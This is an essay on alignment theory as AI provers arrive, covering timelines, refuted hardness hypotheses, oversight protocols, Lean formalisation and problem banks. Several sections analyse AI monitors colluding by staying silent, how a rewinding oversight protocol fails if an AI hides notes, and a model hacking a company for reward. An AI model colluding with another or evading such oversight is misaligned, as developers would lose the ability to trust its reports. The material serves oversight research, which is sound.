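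Some employers are starting to look for this kind of understanding. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) recommends hiring guidelines from a group of computer science theorists, who suggest that departments look at no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test the candidate's understanding of them more carefully than before. Nikola Jurkovic made a related point about alignment in a comment on Nesov's post. AI agents may for a time carry out research well but manage it badly, and companies will then want human experts to supervise large numbers of them. People without a record in the field are less likely to get those jobs.

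Access to the best models may be the hardest thing to plan for. The cost in the rule is the cost to a particular theorist, who may not be able to afford the most publicized provers. Fortnow worries that academic hiring will reward people for having access to more expensive models.

In April 2025, commenters on Nesov's post debated whether outsiders would have access to the best AI models. John Wentworth expected at least one leading company to keep selling something close to its best model, so outsiders could pursue their own agendas without having to persuade anyone at an AI company. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would keep more of their computing power for themselves once AI could speed up their research. Thane Ruthenis added that if progress accelerated, a 90-day lag behind the leader could amount to a gap like the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

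Events since then support Teixeira and Ruthenis's view on the hardest problems, since OpenAI and Anthropic both found their most important results in October with internal models. Wentworth's view still seems right for ordinary lemmas, because publicly available models have become much better at proofs too. But proofs will get easier for outsiders in steps, when companies release models, and could get harder again if a company withdraws one. So a theorist who gets three months with an unusually strong prover should use it on proofs that the rule would otherwise postpone. *Returning to ARC* advertises for an automation lead whose duties include securing access to models and computing power.

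### Christiano's case for preparation

Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that nobody could get competitive work from an AI system without the system taking over. AI systems might propose a new approach in time, but *Returning to ARC* warns that people may not be able to understand it quickly enough to trust it.

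Christiano doubts that waiting to see how current methods fail would teach people much about which theory they need. In his view, a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face to get a reward is already doing, on a small scale, what a more powerful model would do if it tried to take over a government. He also thinks that a description of advanced AI he wrote in 2016 fits the systems of 2026 well, even though he wrote it before the invention of the transformer, the architecture that today's language models use. If so, people can do a good deal of useful thinking in advance.

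Christiano estimates a roughly 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Counting smaller benefits as well, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 2% in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

The bet is more attractive because it could fail early. If ARC's approach is wrong, Christiano sees "a significant probability" that its researchers will find out within 6–12 months. That could save a funder a lot of money. Suppose a four-year programme has a 10% chance of success, and half of all failures become clear after one year. If the funder stops paying then, the expected cost is 0.1 × 4 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.65 years of funding instead of 4. The timing rule leaves out this saving because it treats the theorist as paying the whole cost at the start.

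Christiano also gives a reason not to join ARC. Developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now, so even in the 70–80% of cases where those methods could work in principle, an AI takeover might happen because people applied them badly. A commenter doubted that many of these methods exist, arguing that most alignment work at AI companies is reinforcement learning on tasks loosely connected with good behaviour, and that there is little reason to think it will work on superhuman systems. If the commenter is right, the chance that existing methods can't work even in principle is higher than 20–30%, and a backup is worth more than Christiano estimates.

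### Unfinished research as instructions for AI

Nesov argues that an unfinished agenda can serve as instructions for future AI researchers. This is a different reason to start early, because each clarification people make now improves the instructions. Nesov thinks this applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted models are more likely to be useful soon, so there is already a good case for working on them under short timelines.

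Early conceptual work makes later proving more valuable, because an AI that can prove theorems is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it to prove. One reader compared this with research on ageing, where much of the work is collecting data on very slow processes. AI might analyse thirty years of data in a day, but only if someone has already collected it.

Charbel-Raphaël estimates that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, but some programmes would still be worth starting now. At the illustrative threshold of 0.75 for finding concepts, a programme that costs 5% of its original value would cost 50% of its reduced value, and should still start now. One that costs half of its original value would cost five times its reduced value, and nobody should fund it. The tenfold reduction changes the decision only for programmes that cost more than 7.5% of their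 original value. These costs have to include the value of whatever else the researchers could have done, which is the part of the objection that Charbel-Raphaël emphasises most.

Nesov's argument also depends on somebody running the research later. Jurkovic points out that if the leaders of AI companies decide what their AI agents study, an agenda they don't respect will get no agents, and the early work will have been wasted. Another comment on the post suggests that the most useful preparation is to find a way to check an approach, so that people can safely hand it to AI, and to gather evidence about whether the approach can work at all. By this standard, a precise definition with ten examples of what it should include and exclude is clearly better early work than a long essay on why agency is confusing, because it gives an AI researcher more to work with.

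### The window between mathematics and AI research

Some people expect a period when AI is excellent at mathematics but cannot yet do AI research by itself. Theorists could then learn much more about AI systems while those systems improved at a more ordinary pace. In December 2024, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* described this as a time when AI could serve as "superstar PhD students" on demand but still planned badly over long periods. A reply disputed the deadline of two to three months and said the period could easily last several years.

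The post's deadline was too early. OpenAI's ten August results, discussed in Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026), came about 20 months after the post. Its description of the window was much more accurate, since provers did become very strong while AI systems still struggled with open-ended research, as Epoch AI's November tests showed.

In May 2026, Yudhister Kumar gave a version with more precise dates. Kumar expected that by the first quarter of 2027, an OpenAI model would prove things more efficiently than any human expert, except perhaps one, on almost any well-specified problem. For the end of the window, Kumar used the AI Futures Project's median forecasts of June 2028 for AI automating coding and December 2028 for AI surpassing human AI researchers. The window would then last between one and two years.

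The opening date looks about right, or slightly late. After OpenAI's October release, Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. The model's many failures don't refute Kumar, because experts had failed on those problems too. A fair test would measure whether the model is faster on problems that some expert can solve in a known time. In any case, the window opened first for people inside the companies.

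The closing date is still a forecast. If the window opened in October 2026 and closes when coding is automated in June 2028, it lasts 20 months. A programme that needs 18 months to get from a concept to a theorem that engineers can use would have to start by December 2026. Under this forecast, *h* is low at first and rises steeply in 2028, so assuming a constant *h* overstates the danger of waiting six months and understates the danger of waiting two years.

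The window also helps only with questions that people are ready to ask. Theorists who spend its first year working out their definitions would have little of it left.

### An early burst of results

Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, tentatively expects superhuman AI mathematics to produce a burst of results and then slow down, so that after a few generations proofs of old conjectures would be rare. In *The future of human mathematics*, Hilton argues that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so each doubling of computing power adds only a little to the chance of solving any given problem. In the very long run, computing power cannot keep doubling, because resources can grow no faster than the volume of space a civilisation can reach.

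If Hilton is right, *g* starts high and later falls towards zero. A theorist whose lemma survives several attempts by strong provers should expect less from another year of waiting, and might do better to change the lemma. But *g* may stay high for longer than most alignment plans last. The essay's example of a long shot is a 1% chance of resolving the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November. By December, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) had named P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly find every solution that it can quickly check, the biggest open problem in mathematics. It advised readers not to expect AI to settle the problem soon. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, though he still thinks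 P versus NP needs techniques AI won't find by itself.

Half a year of results is too little to tell an early burst from the start of steady acceleration. However good the provers are, the burst cannot begin in alignment theory until theorists state more of their problems precisely. Hilton advises mathematicians who share these expectations to make the most of the last few years in which human mathematics has practical value.

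### Theorems whose assumptions may fall

Checking the assumptions behind existing theorems is the best example of work that takes so little time, and is so urgent, that under the rule it should be done immediately. Computer scientists often cannot prove that a problem is hard, so they prove that it is hard if some widely believed hypothesis is true. If somebody refutes the hypothesis, the theorem remains correct but is no longer evidence that the problem is hard. A theorist can usually find the hypothesis in an afternoon, and without that check someone may rely for years on a guarantee whose hypothesis is false.

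Three such hypotheses were disproved in October 2026. Two of them concern 3SUM, where a computer has to decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, where it has to find the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network. The textbook methods take time proportional to *n*² and *n*³, and the hypotheses were that no method could lower those exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude found the main algorithm, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it.

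The same algorithm refuted both hypotheses, which shows why one refutation can affect so many results. Researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into a third problem, about finding triangles in a network, to argue that the triangle problem must be hard. Many specialists came to see it as one of the most reliably hard problems in their field. When Claude found a faster algorithm for a version of it, the same conversions gave faster algorithms for the original problems and many others. Within six weeks, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler algorithm for 3SUM and refuted a related hypothesis.

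The other refutation was of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant *c* above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is eventually smaller than *cn* for any such *c*. This also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found a separate refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

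In practice the new algorithm changes nothing for now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So a system that relies on 3-SAT being slow to solve is as secure as before, although a theorem that assumes ETH can no longer be relied on.

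The conclusions of such theorems may still be true. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) recovers many of the lost bounds in geometry from a different hypothesis, with almost the same proofs. Rechecking can also show that a theorem has become stronger. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, so the many theorems about approximate solutions that had assumed it now need one fewer assumption.

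### Which alignment results are affected

One result relevant to safety did depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studied how long it takes to verify a property of a neural network, such as whether its output can ever be positive. A brute-force method divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checks every region. The paper showed that this method is essentially the best possible if the hypothesis is true. That conclusion now has no support, and much faster verification may be possible. The paper's other hardness results rest on a separate assumption and still hold.

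Recent theorems about debate and related forms of oversight do not rest on any of the three hypotheses. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an example. An AI called Alice defends a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it, and she lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice is lying about at least one sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of her list. If a second AI, Bob, checks one paper from the list at random, he will catch a lie at least a quarter of the time. This argument uses only counting, so it holds whatever anyone proves about 3-SAT. The protocol deals with less stable claims, such as one that depends on 50 papers out of 99, by letting Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

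Other oversight results do depend on cryptography. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents four protocols in which a weak verifier checks the work of a single powerful AI. Two of them work against a cheating AI with unlimited computing power. The other two use cryptographic tools to make the AI commit to its answers. They require much less work from the verifier, but they protect only against an AI that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size). *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which studies the limits of filtering harmful prompts and outputs, also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, and ARC's *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) draws on cryptographic ideas.

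The October refutations don't break these results, because an algorithm can beat the Exponential Time Hypothesis and still take far longer than polynomial time. But in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) question whether AI oversight should depend on unproved assumptions, citing the hypothesis's refutation and a related faster attack on a problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. In their protocol, the verifier saves the AI's state, asks a question, then restores the state and asks another. The AI doesn't remember earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them. In one test, the AI's side of the protocol ran about twice as fast as in an existing cryptographic system. The protocol fails if the AI can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind.

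| Result | What it assumes | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force verification is essentially optimal (Froese and colleagues) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | No longer supported |
| Debate over stable claims (Li and colleagues) | No hardness hypothesis | Unaffected |
| Oversight with rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | No hardness hypothesis, but the verifier must control the AI's memory | Unaffected |
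| The two faster single-AI protocols (Chen and colleagues) | Cryptography | Still standing, worth rechecking |

Which results to recheck first should depend on what would happen if their assumptions failed. Froese and colleagues' bound implied that verification was hard, so losing it is mildly good news for safety, and finding out late would endanger nobody. But if the cryptography behind an oversight protocol failed, a developer might keep trusting answers that an AI could now fake. Theorists should therefore start with guarantees that developers already use or plan to use.

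Lean can help with the search, because a hypothesis has to appear either in a theorem's statement or in its list of axioms. But it can also make the problem worse. If a library had declared the Exponential Time Hypothesis as an axiom, anyone could now combine that axiom with the formal refutation to derive a contradiction, and Lean would accept any theorem proved from that contradiction.

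## Preparing alignment problems for AI provers

When a proof costs a few thousand dollars, theorists need to concentrate on stating the problem correctly, because an AI prover works on whatever statement it receives, even if the theorist meant something else. Such mistakes are common even in ordinary mathematics. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, most of them in number theory and combinatorics. People who know both Lean and the subject review every contribution, but contributors have still had to correct 291 statements that didn't express the intended mathematics. An audit of one fixed set of 100 statements found at least 14 with this problem.

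Theorists can close much of this specification gap before seeking a proof. They first choose the objects, write their definitions in Lean, and test the definitions on cases with known answers. They then ask the prover for a counterexample as well as a proof, have someone else translate the statement back into prose, and check the finished proof for added axioms and gaps.

### Two AIs that can report each other

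Suppose a developer has two AI systems check each other's work. Each can report the other's mistakes, or collude by keeping quiet. The developer rewards reports, so each AI earns more by reporting, whatever the other does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating (here, colluding against the developer) but each is tempted not to.

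The theorist wants to prove that collusion is unstable, which needs only three objects: the two actions, the payoffs, and a definition of a stable pair of choices. It helps to keep this list short. The organisers of Lean's AI formalisation leaderboard want problems that people can state mostly with existing definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup. That seems a sensible target for alignment theorists too.

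Call a pair of choices stable if each AI would do strictly worse by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a strict Nash equilibrium. Here is a first attempt in Lean, and it contains a mistake:

```
import Mathlib

inductive Act where
  | collude
  | report

-- u x y is an AI's payoff for choosing x when the other chooses y
def IsStable (u : Act → Act → ℝ) (a b : Act) : Prop :=
  (∀ x, u x b < u a b) ∧ (∀ y, u y a < u b a)

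theorem both_report (u : Act → Act → ℝ) (a b : Act)
    (tempting : ∀ y, u .collude y < u .report y)
    (h : IsStable u a b) : a = .report ∧ b = .report :=
  absurd (h.1 a) (lt_irrefl _)
```

The hypothesis `tempting` means that reporting always has a higher payoff than colluding. The conclusion is that both AIs report in any stable pair. The last line is a complete proof and uses no suspicious axioms.

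But the theorem holds only because no pair of choices is stable in any game. The symbol ∀ means "for every", so `∀ x` covers both actions, including *a*, the one the AI has already chosen. `IsStable` therefore requires the payoff `u a b` to be less than itself, which is impossible. The proof just derives this contradiction, and the same line would prove that both AIs collude.

The theorist got into trouble by using < where the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium has ≤. The usual condition is slightly weaker and still holds when a choice is compared with itself. A contributor to *Formal Conjectures* made almost the same mistake by defining a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose every coefficient is odd. In Lean, a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are all zero, which is even, so no polynomial fit the definition.

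### Testing the definition

The theorist should next try a case where everyone agrees on the answer. If reporting always pays more, then two AIs that both report should be stable. The faulty definition fails this test, and a prover can quickly show that nothing satisfies it. The repair is to compare each choice only with different ones:

```
def IsStable (u : Act → Act → ℝ) (a b : Act) : Prop :=
  (∀ x, x ≠ a → u x b < u a b) ∧ (∀ y, y ≠ b → u y a < u b a)

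theorem known_case (u : Act → Act → ℝ)
    (tempting : ∀ y, u .collude y < u .report y) :
    Stable_pair u := by
  sorry
```

`Stable_pair u` abbreviates `IsStable u .report .report`, the claim that a pair of AIs is stable when both report. In Lean, `sorry` marks a missing proof, which the prover has to supply.

With the repaired definition, the known case is true and the old one-line proof of `both_report` no longer works. The prover now has to use `tempting`. If an AI colluded in a stable pair, switching to reporting would lower its payoff, but `tempting` means switching would raise it. The old proof never used this hypothesis, which was a warning sign.

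A definition can also be too loose, so the theorist should run a second test with a game that rewards silence, where mutual collusion should be stable and mutual reporting should not. In *Formal Conjectures*, tests and basic facts about new definitions make up 36% of the statements.

Next, the theorist should ask the prover for a counterexample. DeepMind's AlphaProof and other provers regularly try both to prove and to disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and people who inspect the results mostly find faulty statements. A surprisingly easy proof of a hard lemma is therefore a reason to reread the lemma. But asking for a counterexample would not have caught the faulty `both_report`, because nothing meets all of its hypotheses and so it has no counterexamples. The theorist should also ask for one example that meets all the hypotheses at once.

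### Translating back and checking the proof

A second reader who doesn't know what the theorist intended should now write out the Lean statement in ordinary prose. Language models can do this, but a model given the name `IsStable` may write "a strict Nash equilibrium", correcting the mistake without mentioning it. Replacing descriptive names with neutral ones and asking for a literal translation helps. A literal translation of the faulty version would read "the AI's payoff is higher than under every action, including the one it took", which is obviously wrong.

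In *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto suggests another check: deriving consequences from the formal version and comparing them with those in the informal literature. This works well for established concepts, but a new definition of honesty has no such literature, so the theorist has to supply the expected consequences.

Of the 291 errors in *Formal Conjectures*, 252 were translation errors, in which the informal statement was clear but the Lean version did not match it. The other 39 came from informal statements that left out conditions or were wrong. Alignment theory will probably have many more errors of this second kind, because its informal statements are much less settled. Comparing the Lean version with the informal statement cannot reveal a mistake that both contain.

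People disagree about whether AI should write the statements. A mathematician seeking Manifund funding for *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean* proposes to write every definition and theorem statement by hand and leave most proofs to AI, having seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier. Most recent contributors to *Formal Conjectures* use AI to write statements, which people then review. Duclaux and colleagues took a middle course, designing the definitions and statements themselves while AI agents wrote most of the Lean. Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines, but it rests on an existing library for logic and ten definitions, few enough for a person to read carefully.

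The prover must not be able to edit the statement, whoever writes it. The final check should use a tool such as Comparator to compare the proved theorem with a protected copy of the original statement, and should reject any remaining `sorry` or unapproved axiom. This catches cheating and gaps in the proof, but it would have passed the faulty `both_report`.

Writing the statement early also makes a later proof more convincing, because nobody could have chosen the statement to suit the proof. When OpenAI formalised its Navier–Stokes proof, it used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only technical details such as notation.

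### A correct answer to the wrong question

Even the repaired theorem could mislead the developer, because it assumes that each AI picks an action without knowing anything about the other. Suppose instead that each AI is a program that can read the other's code, and that both are copies of a program that colludes with exact copies of itself and reports everyone else. Then both collude. If one AI switched to a different program, the other would report it. With the payoffs Duclaux and colleagues use, each AI gets 2 from mutual collusion and at most 0 if its partner reports. So neither AI gains by switching, and collusion is an equilibrium.

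The theorem `both_report` is still true, but it doesn't apply to this developer. No check in Lean can reveal the problem, because it lies in how the developer uses the systems. Someone who knows that both AIs are copies of the same model has to notice that the theorem leaves this out.

Duclaux and colleagues also study intermediate cases, where each program has only partial information about the other. In their experiments, more information made more collusion sustainable. A theorist who had stopped at `both_report` would have missed the practical question of how much a developer should let its AIs learn about one another.

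### What Lean libraries contain

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* appeared in December 2024. Soon afterwards, its author tried to start writing problems in Lean, but found that nobody had formalised probabilistic networks, computational complexity or Nash equilibria. Filling these gaps quickly became too big a project for one undergraduate on a winter break.

Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria is now available in Lean. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, July 2026) proves that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may choose at random. The proof takes 4,768 lines, most of them spent proving Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that certain continuous maps leave some point fixed.

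Mathlib has at least some building blocks for the other two subjects. It defines conditional independence and Markov kernels, which describe random transitions from one space to another. A theorist could use both to build probabilistic networks. Mathlib also defines what it means for a Turing machine to compute a function in polynomial time. The AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which Mario Brčić maintains, collects Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety.

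Duclaux and colleagues' work gives an idea of how much effort a new area takes. They formalised games between programs that search for proofs about each other, within a limit on proof length. The project took about two months, with code changes on 23 days. One of the programs, DupocBot, defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. An early version of the project, 23,000 lines long, showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, but the result depended on an assumption about how long a proof system takes to verify its own proofs. Proving a suitable version of that assumption took another 96,000 lines, about 60% of the whole project.

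That was worth doing because a theorem with a false assumption is as empty as the faulty game. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) had assumed that the resources needed to verify a proof grow in proportion to its length. Duclaux and colleagues could prove only a weaker bound, a fixed power of the length, but this was enough for the result.

For 9 of the 78 pairs of programs studied, the outcome depends on an open question in logic. The theorems cover both possible answers instead of assuming one. Other theorists could write theorems this way when they have a definition ready but don't yet know an important fact.

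### Problem banks

Alignment theorists have been collecting open problems for some time. Kumar (2025) asked researchers for problems to present at a conference in *contributing to an open problems list*, and had already received questions from the Alignment Research Center and suggestions from a causal incentives research group. The largest recent effort comes from Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, whose *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces the subject to mathematicians field by field and sends them to MAIS, a public repository of problems.

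AI wrote most of the first batch. One night in July 2026, Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems while Levine slept. Levine then asked OpenAI's GPT Sol to check whether each problem was really open, well posed, and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the starting list. In a comment under the post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Levine describes the material as over 100 pages in eight research agendas.

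Using another company's model for the audit was sensible, since a model that wrote a flawed problem might well miss the flaw when checking it. While checking one problem, Sol also found a gap in the published proof of a theorem that later work on cooperating programs relies on. The theorem comes from Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Critch corrected its hypothesis, and Duclaux and colleagues have proved a version of the theorem in Lean.

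Relevance is harder to check. "Plausible" is a low standard, and language models are good at making things sound plausible. Levine does not report how many problems the audit rejected, or whether specialists reviewed the rest before release, though readers can submit corrections. Even checking that a problem is open is difficult. Three of the 100 supposedly open statements in a fixed set from *Formal Conjectures* already had answers in the literature.

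The problems in Levine's survey vary in how ready they are for a prover. One concerns an agent trained to collect a coin in a game where the coin is almost always at the right-hand end. The agent may learn to go to the coin, or just to move right. Levine specifies a small network, its training method and a fraction ε of training games in which the coin is elsewhere, then asks how likely the network is to learn the wrong rule. A prover could start on this once someone writes the set-up in Lean.

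Another problem, from singular learning theory, is to extend a measure of a network's complexity to points in training where the usual definition fails. Levine writes that "the definition itself is part of the problem". A prover could test proposed definitions, but a mathematician would need to judge which one is right.

Problem banks also influence what people work on. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that its collection of open problems has to leave out many important questions because a computer must be able to check the answers. A bank for alignment would probably have plenty of problems about debate and few about what honesty is. A funder who measured progress by the number of problems solved would then reward the wrong work. Each entry should therefore include a sentence on what decision the answer would change, as well as the Lean statement and its tests. Theorists also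 have to decide whether to make the bank public, since a developer could train models on it.

### Questions that nobody can state yet

A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* objects that many central alignment problems are either too ill-defined or too hard for mathematicians to make progress on. One example is counterlogicals, or logically impossible suppositions. An AI that follows a fixed program may need to work out what would happen if it took an action its program will never take. The commenter argues that even listing the properties of a good theory of counterlogicals requires philosophical progress. Another commenter, a working mathematician, agrees.

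This objection correctly identifies the difficulty, but trial formalisations can help with the list. Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program, DIMCID, that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, you will defect" and defects if it finds one. They gave a plausible-sounding example in which DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given enough room to search, DIMCID defects against every program, including that one.

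In ordinary logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if DIMCID defects, the statement "if I cooperate, you will defect" is true whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore lead DIMCID to find a proof of that statement, which is what it searches for, and it would defect. Löb's theorem states that if a proof system can prove that a claim is true if provable, then it can prove the claim. The system can therefore prove that DIMCID defects.

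DIMCID was reasoning about its own cooperation, which was impossible, and an impossible supposition implies everything. The faulty `both_report` was provable for the same reason. The formal version therefore gives one requirement for a theory of counterlogicals, which is that "if I cooperate" must not imply everything. People still have to work out what should replace the ordinary "if".

Trial formalisation has clarified questions in pure mathematics too. One of Erdős's problems was whether the values of certain polynomials avoid high powers infinitely often. After several attempts to write the problem in Lean, mathematicians realised that it needed extra conditions and corrected the informal version.

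A theorist should stop formalising when there are no agreed cases left to test a definition against. For example, colleagues may disagree about whether two copies of a model collude if they independently overlook the same mistake. A prover can't settle this, and a Lean definition would only hide the disagreement. A theorist should also stop if each repair to the definition breaks a case that used to work, since the term may then cover several ideas that need separate names. Shafto reaches a similar conclusion about behavioural science, where theory is so limited that it isn't clear what to formalise.

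The Manifund proposal acknowledges that theoretical AI safety is mostly at a "pre-formalization" stage and needs good definitions and conjectures more than proofs. A trial of a definition should therefore be short. Before opening Lean, a theorist could spend a day writing ten cases that the definition should include or exclude, and ask two colleagues to classify them independently. If the colleagues mostly agree, the definition is ready for Lean. Otherwise, the theorist can resume the conceptual work, starting with the cases they disagree about.

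## Whether formal proofs help train stronger AI

The worry behind the training-signal claim is that when a theorist prepares a problem bank well, a developer can also use it to train models. But a theory project may produce finished proofs, unproved statements or new training methods, and these help a model by very different amounts.

### One round of training

Suppose a developer asks a model to prove that two AIs reporting each other is a stable outcome whenever each gains more by reporting than by not reporting. The model attempts eight proofs. Lean accepts two, which receive a reward of 1, and rejects six, which receive 0.

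How much the model learns from each proof depends on how the other attempts did. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use a common method called group relative policy optimization, which gives attempt *i* the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*),

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same statement. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted proof scores 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. A positive score makes the model more likely to write that proof again, and a negative score makes it less likely.

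If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. When the model has a chance *p* of proving the statement on each attempt, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

This is 99% when *p* is 50%, 57% when *p* is 10%, 8% when *p* is 1%, and under 1% when *p* is 0.1%. It falls the same way as *p* approaches 100%. A lemma about debate might therefore be too hard to teach a model anything this spring, good practice in the autumn, and too easy a year later.

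Developers favor training statements that are neither too easy nor too hard for their prover. For *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), ByteDance tested an early version of the prover on every candidate statement, then dropped those it proved more than three times and those it could not prove under any prompt. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a training program that gives less weight to theorems the prover always proves, theorems it has never proved, and theorems with one-step proofs.

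Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), uses a variation on the same loop. It builds a proof step by step, searching a tree of possible next steps while Lean checks each one. It loses one point for each step, which favours short proofs. For each statement, the training program randomly chooses whether AlphaProof should look for a proof or a disproof. AlphaProof learns from finding either, so false conjectures are also useful practice.

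### What a theory project can supply

Models can be trained to imitate finished proofs. Before its main training, AlphaProof's network learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from roughly 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written for Mathlib. Each example pairs the state of a proof with the step the person took next. A thousand alignment lemmas with 50 steps each would give another 50,000 examples, a sixth as many as AlphaProof got from Mathlib.

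That is a large share of the imitation stage, but this stage matters less than it used to. Imitation teaches a prover to write valid Lean and to estimate roughly how hard each goal is. After that, the prover learns mostly from its own successful proofs. A developer whose model already writes Lean well would therefore gain little from another thousand proofs to imitate.

Unproved statements are useful at the later stage, when a prover needs many different problems to attempt. DeepMind had far too few, because people have formalised only a tiny part of the mathematics written in prose. It therefore trained a language model to translate about 1 million ordinary problems into Lean, producing around 80 million formal ones. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but DeepMind kept them because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them (Hubert et al.).

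This matters for alignment theory, where closing the specification gap takes the most effort. A prover would get roughly the same practice from a bad definition of "honest" as from a good one if the resulting problems were about equally hard, so the theorist's care over definitions adds almost nothing to the training value. That care would matter to a developer who wanted to measure whether a model can translate informal mathematics faithfully. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit that found systematic differences between the formal and informal statements in one popular benchmark.

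New training methods can have a wider effect, because a developer can apply them to every statement it already has. For example, Lean reports where the first error in a proof occurs, so Kim and Yun gave partial credit for the steps before it and marked down everything after it. They tested this on models with 7 billion parameters. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's score on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 56.7% to 59.2%. Its score on ProofNet, another set of formal problems, stayed at about 19%.

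These gains are small, even though Kim and Yun set out to improve provers. But theorists could invent a training method by accident. A group that needs many debate lemmas might write a program that generates them at any chosen difficulty. That program could be worth much more to a developer than the lemmas, because it can keep producing new ones.

The three provers used quite different amounts of material.

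| Prover | Examples to imitate | Statements to practise on |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | About 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib | About 80 million, translated by machine |
| ByteDance's prover | Synthetic examples of how to use Lean and other tools | Public Lean datasets and formalised textbooks, filtered by difficulty |
| NanoProof | 92,927 proofs from Mathlib, stored as trees | A machine-translated collection |

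NanoProof is much weaker than the other two. It proved 50.8% of MiniF2F's test problems with 16 attempts at each, while AlphaProof proved 96.3% with its smallest compute budget. But NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power, and Kripner and Straka released everything needed to rebuild it. Training a modest prover therefore no longer requires a large secret collection of statements.

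### One thousand theorems against 80 million

Suppose an alignment group publishes 1,000 new theorem statements in Lean. That is 0.00125% of AlphaProof's 80 million. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 chip-days, or an average of 86 chip-seconds per statement, so at that rate the new statements would have occupied one chip for about a day.

This count makes the group's contribution look negligible because it treats all statements as equal. AlphaProof's 80 million statements came from only about 1 million different problems, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as ranging from middle school to olympiad level. Most of them would be trivial for a strong prover in late 2026.

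The formula for mixed results gives a rough correction. If a prover has a 99.9% chance of proving a school problem, eight attempts give a mixed result only 0.8% of the time. If it has a 30% chance of proving an alignment lemma, eight attempts give a mixed result 94% of the time, so the prover is about 118 times as likely to learn something from the lemma. If all 80 million statements were as easy as the school problem, the 1,000 lemmas would provide 0.15% of the useful practice, rather than the uncorrected 0.00125%.

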